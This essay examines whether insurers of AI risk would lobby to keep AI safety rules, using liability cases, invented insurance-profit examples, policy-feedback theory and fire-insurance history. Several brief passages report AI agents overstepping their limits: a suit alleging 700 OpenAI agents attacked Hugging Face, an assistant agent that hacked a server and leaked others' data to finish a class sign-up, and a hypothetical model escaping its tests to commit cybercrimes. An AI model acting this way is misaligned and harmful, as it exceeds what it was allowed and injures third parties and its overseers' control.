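# Insurers as a Political Constituency for AI Safety Requirements

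## How liability insurance works, and what it means to defend a safety rule

Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays what its policyholder legally owes to people it has harmed. Drivers, doctors and airlines buy it, and a few insurers now sell it for harm caused by artificial intelligence. Accidents cost insurers money, so insurers have sometimes worked to prevent them. American fire insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical equipment, and car insurers lobbied for laws requiring air bags, as Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Governments have begun to write safety requirements for AI. California, for example, requires major AI companies to report their safeguards to the state. Companies that dislike such a requirement can lobby for its repeal, and insurers of AI risk might oppose them. If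 insurers did so reliably, they would form a constituency, meaning an organised group with a lasting stake in a rule that acts to keep it when someone threatens it.

Whether insurers would defend a safety rule is separate from whether insurance makes companies more careful. An insurer could persuade all its clients to improve their testing without ever contacting a legislator, or lobby hard for a law while doing nothing about its own clients.

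### Who owes the customer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, and it refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information its chatbot gave customers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

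An AI system has no legal personality, as the law firm Barnes Law explains in *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), so a claim must be made against a person or a company. Usually there are several possible defendants. The developer builds the AI model, and the deployer uses it in its business, as Air Canada did. There may also be a toolmaker, a platform and a cloud host between them, and *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* in The Business Times points out that each controls only part of what happens. The contracts among these companies often determine whether a deployer that has paid its customer can recover any of the money from its supplier. Developers can also face claims directly. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over an attack that 700 of its AI agents allegedly made on another company, Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and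 California Sent the Bill* (2026).

### Negligence and strict liability

Moffatt won under the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. The passenger had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently gave wrong or misleading information, and that relying on the information was reasonable and led to a financial loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that having a correct page elsewhere on its site did not excuse this.

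Under strict liability, whoever carries out a dangerous activity pays for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, however careful they were. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a study of American law, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals as examples.

A Chinese case illustrates the distinction between strict liability and liability for fault. An AI app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, then "promised" to pay ¥100,000 if the answer proved wrong. The user sued the company behind the app, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Chinese courts class generative AI as a service, so strict liability for defective products does not apply, according to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*. The company is liable only if it was at fault, and a wrong answer alone does not prove fault.

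American law has strict rules that might reach AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal that a user sets. Weil and colleagues find gaps or doubts in all of them:

- Products liability applies to sellers of defective products. Courts judge design and warnings by something close to a test of reasonable care, and an agent sold as a service may escape the rule altogether.
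- The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities requires, in its newer formulation, a highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everybody takes reasonable care, and an activity that is not in common use. Applying it to a software project would be a large legal innovation.
- Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Courts could extend it to AI agents, but this too is speculative.

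That leaves negligence as the main basis for claims, and it is hard to prove. The injured person must identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and that would have prevented the loss, but nobody yet knows how to prevent many of these failures. The Business Times describes an assistant agent told to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data was down, so the agent hacked it and leaked other people's personal information in the process. Nobody had told it to hack anything, and it is not obvious which company was careless.

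Under negligence, an insurer can pay less by preventing accidents or by winning in court. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI risk, and has a commercial interest in presenting insurers favorably, which makes this unflattering example somewhat more credible. Under strict liability, evidence of carelessness matters much less. The insurer can still dispute the cause and size of a loss, but the surest way to pay less is to have fewer or smaller accidents.

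### What the insurer pays

The C$812 Air Canada had to pay was too small to justify an insurance claim, so here is an invented case with larger numbers. A freight company uses an AI agent to book cargo. The agent books a customer's vaccines into an unrefrigerated container, and the customer loses stock worth $2.4 million. A court finds the freight company negligent because it let the agent book medical cargo with no human check.

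The freight company holds a liability policy, for which it pays a premium of $30,000 a year. The policy has a deductible of $100,000, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself, and a policy limit of $2 million, the most that the insurer will pay. For a loss L, a deductible D and a limit M, the insurer pays

min(max(L − D, 0), M).

| Customer's loss | Insurer pays | Freight company pays |
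|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| $900,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| $2,400,000 | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |

Some policies subtract the deductible from the limit, in which case the insurer would pay $1.9 million in the last row. If the freight company cannot pay its $400,000, the customer does not receive that money. A company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful because it can lose only the assets it has.

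Liability policies commonly pay for the policyholder's lawyers as well. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, launched AI policies in May 2025 through the start-up Armilla. These policies cover court claims against a business when an underperforming AI product harms a customer or a third party. Other insurers have started to write exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover. If the freight company's policy had an AI exclusion, every figure in the insurer's column would be zero.

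Before selling the policy, the insurer decides whether to take the risk, at what price and on what conditions, a process called underwriting. Suppose that one freight company in a hundred has an accident like this each year. The expected payment is then $20,000 per policy, and the remaining $10,000 of the premium goes to staff, sales, the cost of capital and profit. An insurer with a thousand such policies collects $30 million and expects to pay $20 million, a loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums earned) of 67%. The insurance itself can make this estimate wrong, because a company that knows somebody else will pay may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. The deductible partly remedies this, since the policyholder still pays part of any loss.

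If the thousand companies' accidents are independent, the insurer will receive between four and sixteen claims in about nineteen years out of twenty, and can plan for that. Accidents involving AI may not be independent. Weil and colleagues warn that when only a few developers supply the underlying models, one model's failure may harm many applications. If a faulty model update made the agents at a hundred of the freight companies misbook in the same month, the insurer would owe $200 million, nearly seven times its annual premiums.

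To prepare for a bad year, an insurer can hold a great deal of spare capital, which is expensive, or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer might agree, for a fee, to pay the part of a year's claims between $40 million and $190 million. The insurer would then bear $50 million of the bad year's claims. As Trout notes, capital ultimately limits how much risk insurers can take on, and volatile losses use it up fastest. An insurer that cannot buy reinsurance for AI losses will probably sell less AI cover, or none.

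### Policy feedback and constituencies

Policy feedback is the way a rule, once in force, creates groups that later support or attack it. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviewed research on this process under the phrase "policies produce politics", whereas most accounts of politics start with interest groups and end with laws. When a law hands out money, access or advantages, the people who receive them organise to keep them. After Congress made the pensions of Civil War veterans more generous, for example, the veterans mobilised to demand still better ones. The groups that attack a rule matter as much as those that support it. American regulations of the late 1960s and early 1970s applied to many industries at once, which made executives more aware of the interests they shared. Companies responded by forming or reviving organisations that spoke for many industries, such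 as the Business Roundtable and the United States Chamber of Commerce.

In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines and, in the same law, closed down the agency that had protected them from competition. That reform lasted. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed dozens of tax breaks for companies and wealthy investors and used the money to lower rates for millions of people. But Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), describes how politicians of both parties then created new tax breaks, until the tax code was again less neutral and more complicated. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) partly blame Congress for leaving its procedures for passing tax bills unchanged, which let lobbyists seek new breaks through the same process. Patashnik argues more generally that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement and people become invested in the new one.

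The tax reform also gave many people small gains while imposing large losses on a few. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, the direct beneficiaries of such a reform rarely organise, because each has too little at stake. When it does find defenders, they are often service providers who earn money under it. An AI safety rule would similarly make a great many people slightly safer at a cost to a few rich and well-organised companies, and the public is unlikely to hire lobbyists. Insurers are candidates for the service provider's role because they are few, already organised, and pay claims when accidents happen.

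This is only a reason to look. Pierson wrote that the examples were persuasive but that nobody knew how common policy feedback was or when to expect it. Twenty years later, Patashnik and Zelizer still complained that scholars knew much less about when feedback fails to appear than about what it can do. They repeated a colleague's criticism that researchers had mostly studied cases where feedback occurred.

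### Pricing, requiring and lobbying

An insurer has three ways to influence safety. It can price the risk, charging the freight company less if a human checks medical cargo. It can require safeguards as a condition of cover, refusing to insure a company that lacks the human check, or denying a payout if the company later drops it. And it can act in politics, by lobbying, testifying, suing or paying for campaigns, to create or keep a public rule.

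Much of the argument about AI insurance concerns how insurers price risk and what precautions they require. Trout wrote in answer to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. Neither view settles whether insurers will defend a public safety rule. A condition in an insurance policy binds only the companies that buy the policy, and only while the policy lasts. A client who dislikes the condition can also look for a laxer insurer. A public rule binds even companies that have no insurance. If a government proposes to drop the rule, an insurer that only prices risk and requires precautions can easily respond at the next renewal by charging more, adding an exclusion, or refusing to sell cover, but none of these helps the rule survive. An insurer is a constituency in the full sense only if it also acts in politics.

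Four tests separate such an insurer from one that would simply prefer the rule to stay:

1. Does the insurer lose money if the rule goes?
2. Is it organised to act?
3. Has it acted when a rule was threatened?
4. Did it keep acting over years?

The loss in the first test has to be one the insurer cannot pass on to policyholders. If it can raise premiums within a year of the repeal, it may lose very little, and the greater risk may even bring it more customers.

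An organised constituency has a trade association, staff and a budget, and is free to use them. Some large companies insure themselves through a captive, an insurer they own; Trout names Google and Microsoft. A captive is unlikely to lobby for a rule that its parent wants repealed. A mutual, which its policyholders own, is more independent because no single member controls the board, but one made up only of AI companies would still answer to them.

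An insurer's past support for a rule is better evidence of what it will do later if the rule was in danger at the time. Backing a popular bill as it passes takes little effort, and is weak evidence of what the insurer would do ten years later, when the public's attention is elsewhere and the regulated companies are still lobbying. Even support given under pressure may not last. The politicians behind the 1986 tax reform beat hundreds of lobbyists who were trying to bury the bill in committee, but over the next twenty years their coalition fell apart and the tax breaks came back.

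## When theory says an insurer gains from a safety rule

The first of the four tests, whether an insurer loses money when a safety rule is removed, is partly a question for economic theory. Most of that theory comes from a debate among legal scholars about whether insurers make their customers safer, which is a slightly different question.

### The argument over private regulation

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do some of the work of regulators and courts. Setting safety standards takes a great deal of information, and government regulators have no particular advantage in collecting it. They also aren't paid by results, according to a condensed version of the article from the Cato Institute. An insurer has to collect the information anyway to set its prices. Like a regulator, it works out which precautions are worth taking, and like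 a court, it investigates accidents and decides who caused them. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that in some areas the law does little more than apply simple rules under which somebody is either always or never liable, and people turn to insurers instead.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects the usual reasons an insurer would reduce accidents, even though accidents create its market. Once the insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Safer customers are cheaper to cover, so the insurer can offer lower prices and win business. Large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it. And a company that agrees to strict precautions is probably careful already, so the insurer wants it as a customer.

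In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued against the view that insurers improve loss prevention. They blame moral hazard and, according to Avraham and Porat in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, present evidence that insurers harm loss prevention more than they help it overall. They also object to counting deductibles as a safety measure, because they see a deductible as simply less insurance. Trout thinks this is misleading, because even a small deductible can change how people behave.

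Avraham and Porat, also sceptics, give three reasons why insurers hold back. An insurer that takes over a client's safety inspections may itself become liable if there is an accident. An insurer that warns company directors about a risk can make them easier to sue, since they can no longer claim ignorance. And good safety advice helps rival insurers, who can copy it.

Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often, by how much and under what conditions. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, describe seven kinds of activity through which liability insurers can try to reduce harm. Six are pricing by risk, underwriting, designing contracts, managing claims, loss-prevention services, and research and education. The seventh, engagement with public regulators, is the only political one.

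### Trout's two steps

Trout tries to work out when insurance has a positive net regulatory effect, meaning that insurers' loss prevention reduces harm by more than moral hazard increases it. If insurance makes a group of companies careless enough to have three more accidents a year, and their insurer's inspections prevent five, the net effect is two fewer accidents.

Trout first asks what stops uninsured companies from taking enough care. If courts worked perfectly, and every company understood its risks and could pay for all the harm it caused, an insurer would have nothing to correct. Trout therefore lists the distortions that insurers might correct and looks for them among the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

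| What distorts a company's care | What an insurer could do | Trout's view of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The company could not pay for a disaster | Charge for the expected loss every year, in advance | Little evidence of this among the major developers |
| Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy it | Pay for research and spread it among clients | A serious problem |
| One company's disaster would ruin the reputation of all | Hold all its clients to a minimum standard | A serious problem |
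| Managers underestimate rare disasters | Study the disasters and put a price on them | Common in young companies with optimistic founders |

If AI companies neglect safety because they are racing to dominate a market, an accurate premium alone will not slow them down, since they face the same costs and benefits as before. But an insurer does not care which of its clients wins the race, so Trout thinks it could enforce a minimum safety standard if it also inspects its clients or refuses to cover the worst of them.

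Trout sees the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He defines a catastrophe as an acute, infrequent accident costing over $100 million. Customers who fear a dangerous product can stop buying it, which gives its maker a reason to be careful even without insurance or lawsuits, but outsiders have no such power. His example is an AI model that escapes from a company's tests and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. California alleges something similar against OpenAI in the Hugging Face case.

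The second step is to ask whether the insurer will actually do the work. Trout examines four conditions:

- **The policyholder.** Insurers put much more effort into large companies than into consumers and small businesses, because each inspection protects more money.
- **The risk.** They struggle with harms that appear decades later, as asbestos injuries did, and with technology that changes quickly. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more of their attention than smaller ones.
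- **The insurer.** Specialists and mutuals tend to be better at controlling moral hazard.
- **The market.** Competition sometimes makes insurers work harder. In other cases an insurer with few rivals does more, because it keeps more of the benefit.

Trout concludes that AI developers would take the most care if a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, covered a few of them against catastrophes. He does not expect this to happen unless governments make such insurance compulsory. Compulsory cover would suit his employer, an AI insurer, although two research organisations paid for the study.

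The two steps predict how much harm insurance prevents. Trout includes lobbying for stricter regulation among the ways insurers reduce losses, alongside inspections and research. But lobbying affects profits quite differently from an inspection, because a law reduces the claims of every insurer in the market, while an inspection reduces the claims of the insurer that pays for it.

### What a safety rule does to profits

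In this invented example, an insurer has 100 policies, each with a premium of $1 million a year. It spends 60% of its premiums on claims and 25% on expenses, leaving 15% as profit. After it has sold the year's policies, the government introduces a safety rule that cuts the average client's claims from $0.6 million a year to $0.4 million.

| | Before the rule | Year the rule arrives | After renewal |
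|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $100m | $100m | $66.7m |
| Claims | $60m | $40m | $40m |
| Expenses | $25m | $25m | $16.7m |
| Profit | $15m | $35m | $10m |

In the first year the insurer makes an extra $20 million, because it set its prices before the rule reduced claims. When the policies come up for renewal, its rivals' claims have fallen too, and they cut their prices to win its customers. If competition brings claims back to 60% of premiums, the premium per customer falls to about $0.67 million and the insurer's profit falls to $10 million a year, which is $5 million less than before the rule. To earn $15 million again, it would need 150 customers instead of 100.

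Four years of lower profits cancel the first year's $20 million gain. On these figures, an insurer benefits from the rule only if it discounts future profits at more than 25% a year.

The example assumes that prices adjust quickly. Sølvsten explains in *Do insurers adjust prices for adoption of loss prevention* that, in theory, when insurers bid against each other for a client, the expected savings from preventing losses should show up in the price. The example also assumes that the insurer's expenses fall in line with its premiums, which is generous, since staff and offices cost much the same. If expenses stayed at $25 million and the insurer still earned 15% of premiums, the premium would settle at about $0.76 million and the profit at $11.5 million. Competition might also leave the insurer with the same profit in dollars as before. Without new customers, the insurer does not gain permanently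 in any of these versions.

Now suppose the rule has been in force for years and the government repeals it without warning, just after the insurer has sold a year's policies at $0.67 million each. Claims rise by $20 million, and the insurer loses $10 million instead of earning $10 million. The loss happens only once, because at the next renewal the premium returns to $1 million and the profit to $15 million. If the government announces the repeal before renewal, the insurer loses nothing and earns $5 million a year more than it did under the rule.

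On these assumptions, an insurer has a reason to fight a repeal only if it comes too suddenly for the insurer to change its prices first. Repeals usually come with some notice. A court can strike a rule down more abruptly, but even so, accidents may take a while to increase, and most policies would have expired by then.

The insurer would save the same $20 million if, instead of requiring safeguards, the government limited how much injured people can recover in court, and the average client's claims again fell from $0.6 million to $0.4 million. Every figure in the table would stay the same, but there would be just as many accidents as before, and the victims would bear $20 million a year of losses that the insurer used to pay.

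An insurer may even prefer the cap. A safety rule affects only future accidents, but a cap that applied to pending claims would also reduce what the insurer owes on old policies. Its clients would help it lobby for a cap because a cap protects them too, while they may well be campaigning against a safety rule, which costs them money.

### When the result changes

In practice, prices may not adjust within a year. Avraham and Porat report that after Texas capped some damages in medical lawsuits in 2003, malpractice premiums fell, but payouts fell much faster. The ratio of premiums to payouts rose from 4.4 to 24.9. Zabinski and Black, who calculated the ratio, think insurers lobby for caps because they can pass the savings on slowly.

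The same delay would make a safety rule more profitable. If the premium in the example took three years to fall to its new level, in equal steps, the insurer would gain $35 million before its profits fell below their starting level. It would also lose $35 million after a surprise repeal if it could raise prices only at that speed. An insurer that can choose will cut prices slowly and raise them quickly. The insurers with the most to lose from repeal are therefore those that cannot raise prices freely, for instance because a state regulator must approve increases or because they have sold policies at a fixed price for several years. A five-year policy sold just before repeal would cost the insurer in the example $20 million in each of the five years.

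**Unpredictable losses.** An insurer can charge for high claims that it can predict, but rare and enormous claims are more difficult. Suppose the insurer in the example also faces a one-in-fifty chance each year that a single AI failure will hit all its clients and cost it $500 million. The average cost is $10 million a year. But European law requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so it would need roughly another $500 million in capital. If investors want an 8% return on that money, holding it costs $40 million a year, four times the average loss.

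A safety rule that prevented the failure would therefore save the insurer $50 million a year, compared with $20 million for the rule that reduced ordinary claims. Without the first rule, insurers might not sell the cover at all. They typically leave the market when they face a new kind of catastrophe, as Trout notes of terrorism insurance after the September 2001 attacks and of early nuclear power. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price a known risk reasonably well even when they are unsure how likely it is, and that the ruinous losses come from risks nobody had thought about.

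If repealing a safety rule would close the market, the insurer would lose its profits every year and could not recover them by raising prices. In theory, this is an insurer's strongest reason to defend the rule. It applies mainly to specialists, because a large general insurer can stop covering AI catastrophes and move its capital into hurricane insurance. A general insurer can also exclude AI catastrophes from its policies, which would protect it as well as the rule does and requires no lobbying.

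**Compulsory purchase.** Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, points out that most Americans cannot buy a house without a mortgage, or get a mortgage without home insurance, and that most states require drivers to have liability cover. An insurer in such a market has more power over its customers' behaviour, because they cannot avoid its conditions by going uninsured. But it gains less from a safety rule, because lower premiums bring few new customers when almost everybody is already insured. The insurer in the example would therefore stay at $10 million.

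The insurer would certainly defend the requirement to buy insurance. If the government dropped that requirement and half the clients left, profits would fall by half, and the insurer could not recover the lost profits at renewal. A law that combined compulsory insurance with safety standards would give insurers a lasting stake in the insurance requirement but perhaps not much of one in the standards.

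**Mutual ownership.** Savings on a mutual's claims belong to its policyholders. In the example, a mutual's members would together pay about $33 million a year less in premiums, and there would be no outside shareholders to lose the $5 million in profit. Even Avraham and Porat accept that mutuals are keener to prevent losses than for-profit insurers are. But the members are also the companies that have to obey the rule, so a mutual is a natural defender only of rules that are cheap to follow. If compliance costs each member $0.5 million a year and saves it $0.33 million in premiums, the members will want the rule gone, and their insurer will probably not lobby against them.

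**Long-lived investments.** An insurer that has spent $30 million on a laboratory for testing AI agents cannot easily move the money elsewhere. Trout reports that research on the near collapse of the American liability insurance market in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers need the law to be stable, or at least to change slowly and predictably. Otherwise they cannot set prices or tell which safety investments will pay off. An insurer with a lot invested under the present law has a reason to oppose repeal, but it has the same reason to oppose a stricter new rule that would make its laboratory obsolete, so it is more likely to defend an existing rule than to have asked for it.

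### Higher standards and more lost lawsuits

A safety rule can also increase claims, because it makes negligence much easier to prove against a company that skipped a required precaution.

In another invented case, a group of companies has ten accidents a year, and half the victims win in court, so the insurer pays five claims. The government then requires a human to check certain decisions made by AI agents, and accidents fall to six. But most of the six happen at companies that ignored the requirement, and 90% of the victims win. The insurer now pays 5.4 claims on average, so its costs rise by 8% even though accidents fall by 40%. Under strict liability, it would have paid ten claims before the rule and six after it.

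Trout accepts that insurers may resist safety improvements for this reason, and thinks strict liability suits regulation by insurance better. He also notes that an insurer has little reason to reward clients for being much more careful than the law requires, since it pays only for harm that breaches a legal duty.

But if courts treat a company that followed a safety rule as having taken reasonable care, the rule gives the insurer's lawyers a defence as well as preventing accidents, so the insurer would want to keep it. Whether an insurer supports a rule therefore depends largely on how the rule is written, and in particular on whether compliance protects a company in court.

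### Who pays for prevention and lobbying

Suppose an insurer in the first example invents a software test that cuts its clients' claims from $0.6 million to $0.4 million. Its rivals still charge $1 million a policy. It can charge $0.9 million, earn $0.25 million on each policy instead of $0.15 million, and take their customers as well. It would gain far less from a public rule, which would cut its rivals' claims too and give it no advantage.

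The advantage lasts until rivals copy the test. Premiums then fall for everyone, and the insurer that paid for the research is left with lower profits. Insurers that foresee this will do too little research. American car insurers avoided the problem by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings, but Trout calls such cooperation the exception. He thinks insurers would do more research in a market with only one or a few of them, because they would keep more of the benefit.

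Conversely, an insurer that requires an expensive test may lose clients to rivals that don't. A law requiring the test would end that competition, so a strict insurer has more reason than a lax one to want its own conditions made compulsory.

Lobbying for the law has its own free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When all members of a group will benefit from something whether or not they helped to get it, each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Suppose five insurers would each lose $20 million from a surprise repeal, and a $5 million campaign would reduce the chance of repeal by 20 percentage points. The campaign is worth $20 million to the five together but only $4 million to each, which is less than it costs, so none of them will pay for it unless they can agree to share the bill.

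Olson thought that small groups are better than large ones at acting together for a shared benefit, and that large groups manage it mainly when their association also offers something only paying members receive. Insurers do fairly well on both counts. In many lines a few big companies have most of the business, and an association can offer its members things such as pooled claims data. Insurers in the United States also have unusual legal freedom to cooperate, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act largely exempts insurance from federal competition law, except in cases of boycott, coercion or intimidation. They also know their regulators well. Avraham and Porat cite a study that found that 38% of 271 state insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018 later worked in the industry.

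An association that can lobby for a safety rule can equally lobby for a cap on damages. It also speaks for all its members, and those that have excluded AI from their policies will not want to spend much on AI safety. The industry as a whole easily passes the second test, whether insurers are organised to act. It is less clear that the insurers that would lose money from repeal could direct the industry's associations.

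### Do insurers profit from danger?

Avraham and Porat argue that insurers collectively gain when the level of risk is a little higher than is good for society. Each insurer wants its own clients to have fewer accidents this year, but without accidents nobody would buy insurance. They do not think this applies to extreme losses that could bankrupt insurers, and they leave open whether insurers raise risks on purpose.

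The profit example shows how this could happen. If profit is a fixed share of premiums, anything that permanently lowers claims also lowers profit, so the insurer was better off at $15 million than at $10 million.

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2020), in *(Non-)Insurance Markets, Loss Size Manipulation and Competition*, tested a version of the idea in a laboratory. Five participants played consumers, who received €20 in each round and had a 60% chance of losing some or all of it. Other participants played insurers, who chose how much the consumers could lose and what to charge for cover. A single insurer set the possible loss at €16.44 on average and charged €11.59. When two insurers competed, the premium fell to €4.99 and the insurers made almost no profit. They still set the possible loss at €7.71, because nobody would have needed insurance if it had fallen too low.

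In a third version, the two insurers could arrange smaller losses for their own customers, while anyone without cover risked the full €20. More than 95% of consumers bought insurance, and the insurers made €7.27 a round. An insurer that protects only its customers gives other people a reason to buy cover, but a public rule doesn't give them that reason because it also protects people who have not paid.

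Real insurers cannot choose the size of a loss as freely as the players in the experiment could. The model behind the experiment is also more encouraging about dangers that are already large enough to insure against. It predicts that competing insurers will reduce those losses until insurance is only just worth buying.

The main reply to Avraham and Porat is that the industry as a whole has the interest they describe, but individual companies make the decisions. An insurer that makes its clients safer can take business from one that does not, and an insurer that held back would give up that profit for the benefit of its competitors. Olson's collective action problem therefore also prevents insurers from cooperating to keep risk high. Trout adds that most of what insurers do already goes towards reducing risk, and cites Abraham and Schwarcz as doubting the claim, although they are sceptical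 of insurers as regulators. The reply is weaker where insurers act through their associations, which exist to serve common interests. Hinloopen and Soetevent admit that the facts are also hard to establish, because nobody can observe how large losses would have been without the insurers.

Avraham and Porat's most relevant example is the driverless car, which some forecasters expected to shrink car insurance by 60% by 2050. In 2018 General Motors asked the American road safety regulator to let its driverless cars onto the market. Insurers called for more regulation and more data, and some wanted the regulator to refuse. The insurers' research institute objected to cars without high-beam headlights, which Avraham and Porat say a car guided by radar and lasers does not need. They suspect the insurers were protecting their market. *Loss Modification Incentives for Insurers* says an association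 of Californian insurers also wanted manufacturers to bear all liability for crashes involving these cars, which would have moved the claims away from drivers' policies.

Yet an insurer that only feared an unproven technology would have asked for the same things. These insurers did lobby for stricter rules on a product run by AI, but their letters to the regulator cannot show which motive was stronger. The motive matters for predicting what AI insurers will do. Car insurers could accept a delay to driverless cars because they already had a large business insuring human drivers. A company that sells cover for AI needs businesses to use AI, so it gains from a safety rule that slows adoption only if the rule also makes the risk easier to insure.

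## Fire insurers, Underwriters Laboratories and boiler inspection

People who sell AI insurance often cite American fire insurance as proof that insurers can make a dangerous technology safer. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist call it a "tried and true playbook". Dattani and Kvist founded the company that Trout works for, so all three have an interest in the comparison. Their first example is the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 and that encouraged people to build in brick. They then turn to the insurers who funded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical equipment.

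The 140 years between those two events are less encouraging. The early American mutuals grew out of volunteer fire companies, and nobody expected them to make money, according to Baranoff, a historian of the industry. Joint-stock insurers, which belong to shareholders, became prominent after the War of Independence, and they resemble an investor-owned AI insurer much more than Franklin's mutual does.

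### Paying for fires without preventing them

In 1835 a fire destroyed New York's business district and bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 fire insurers. Insurers responded by selling policies in many cities so that no single fire could ruin them, but this did nothing to reduce the risk of fire. By the 1860s national companies were competing in hundreds of towns, which kept premiums too low to pay for the kind of fire that might burn down a city once or twice in a generation.

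In 1866, 75 companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters. Crawford and Goh's favourable account, *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (2025), describes the board's purpose as setting guidelines for cover and reducing the risk of fire. Baranoff describes it mainly as an attempt to raise prices by agreement, which its members abandoned by 1870. In 1871 the Great Chicago Fire bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 fire insurers doing business in the city, and policyholders there recovered about 40% of what insurers owed them. In 1872 a fire in Boston bankrupted another 32 companies. The National Board again tried and failed to fix prices nationally. In 1877 its members left pricing to local boards of insurance agents, and the National Board turned to fire prevention and statistics.

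The local boards kept prices up, which reduced the need for prevention. The sociologist Marc Schneiberg told Rhodes (2015), for *Conflagration in Baltimore*, that insurers "really didn't care" about high losses if premiums stayed in proportion, because they could just raise rates. This is consistent with the profit example in the last section. As late as 1904, owners typically got no discount for putting up a fire-resistant building. Critics said that insurers made cities more dangerous by charging the same rates for safe and unsafe buildings.

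The way insurers sold policies made this worse. Independent agents chose most of the risks and earned a commission on each policy, whether or not the building burned down. Because the boards had ruled out competition on price, insurers competed for agents by paying higher commissions and accepting worse buildings. *Combining New Institutionalisms* (Schneiberg 2005) shows that commissions rose from about 5% of premiums in the 1850s to more than 20% by 1900.

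The factory mutuals were an exception. These were groups of large industrial companies, at first New England mill owners, that insured one another and inspected members' buildings. Each member helped pay for the others' fires, so all had a reason to insist on precautions. The mutuals also took customers from the stock insurers, which limited how far the cartels could raise rates. According to *Regulating American Industries* (Schneiberg and Bartley 2001), the stock insurers kept mutuals out of their associations and tried to legislate them out of existence. So some of the industry's early political work targeted a kind of insurer with a particularly strong interest in prevention.

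### The laboratory

The stock insurers did not know how to price the risk that electricity brought. In 1892 the companies due to insure the Chicago World's Fair considered refusing, because the builders had run miles of electric wiring behind walls of jute and plaster. Chicago's underwriters hired William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, to examine the wiring and exhibits. They then insured the fair, partly because of his inspections.

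Merrill had already proposed to his employer, the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, that electrical equipment be tested before it went on sale, but the board turned him down, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories. In Chicago he found backers among the stock insurers and some electrical manufacturers, and in 1894 he opened a laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station. He had $350 worth of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. In 1895 he and his small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The National Board then began to contribute, and the laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901.

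By 1916 a test took a month on average. The manufacturer applied, sent samples and paid a fee whether or not the product passed, and about half of products passed. The laboratory reported successful products to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. From 1906 it also labelled approved goods, which involved repeat tests and factory visits. Councils of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance underwriters, had to approve the laboratory's findings. An underwriter who saw the label could therefore know something about a building's wiring without examining it.

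### From model codes to city law

A label works only if builders use labelled products and install them properly, so insurers wanted laws requiring this. In 1873 the National Board's president, Henry Oakley, was already urging members to "shape legislation" against great fires. The Board published a model building law in 1891, and in 1892 it called together the electrical inspectors whose work led to a national electrical code in 1897. Underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a research institute in Washington. The association used the laboratory's results in its codes and helped lobby for them. Merrill was its president in 1910 and 1911.

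A model code has no legal force until a government adopts it. The National Board wrote its 1905 building code as a complete piece of legislation, so that a city council could pass it unchanged or amend the parts it disliked. Many cities did so.

In February 1904 a fire in Baltimore burned for more than 30 hours and destroyed over 1,500 buildings. Firefighters who came by train from Washington found that their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. The National Board sent engineers to inspect other large cities, and in 1906 it reported on 55 of them, at a cost of $183,635. Within 18 months of its first report, 43 of the inspected cities had spent $5 million on fire defences, about $27 for every dollar the Board had spent. St Louis carried out 55% of the recommendations within a year.

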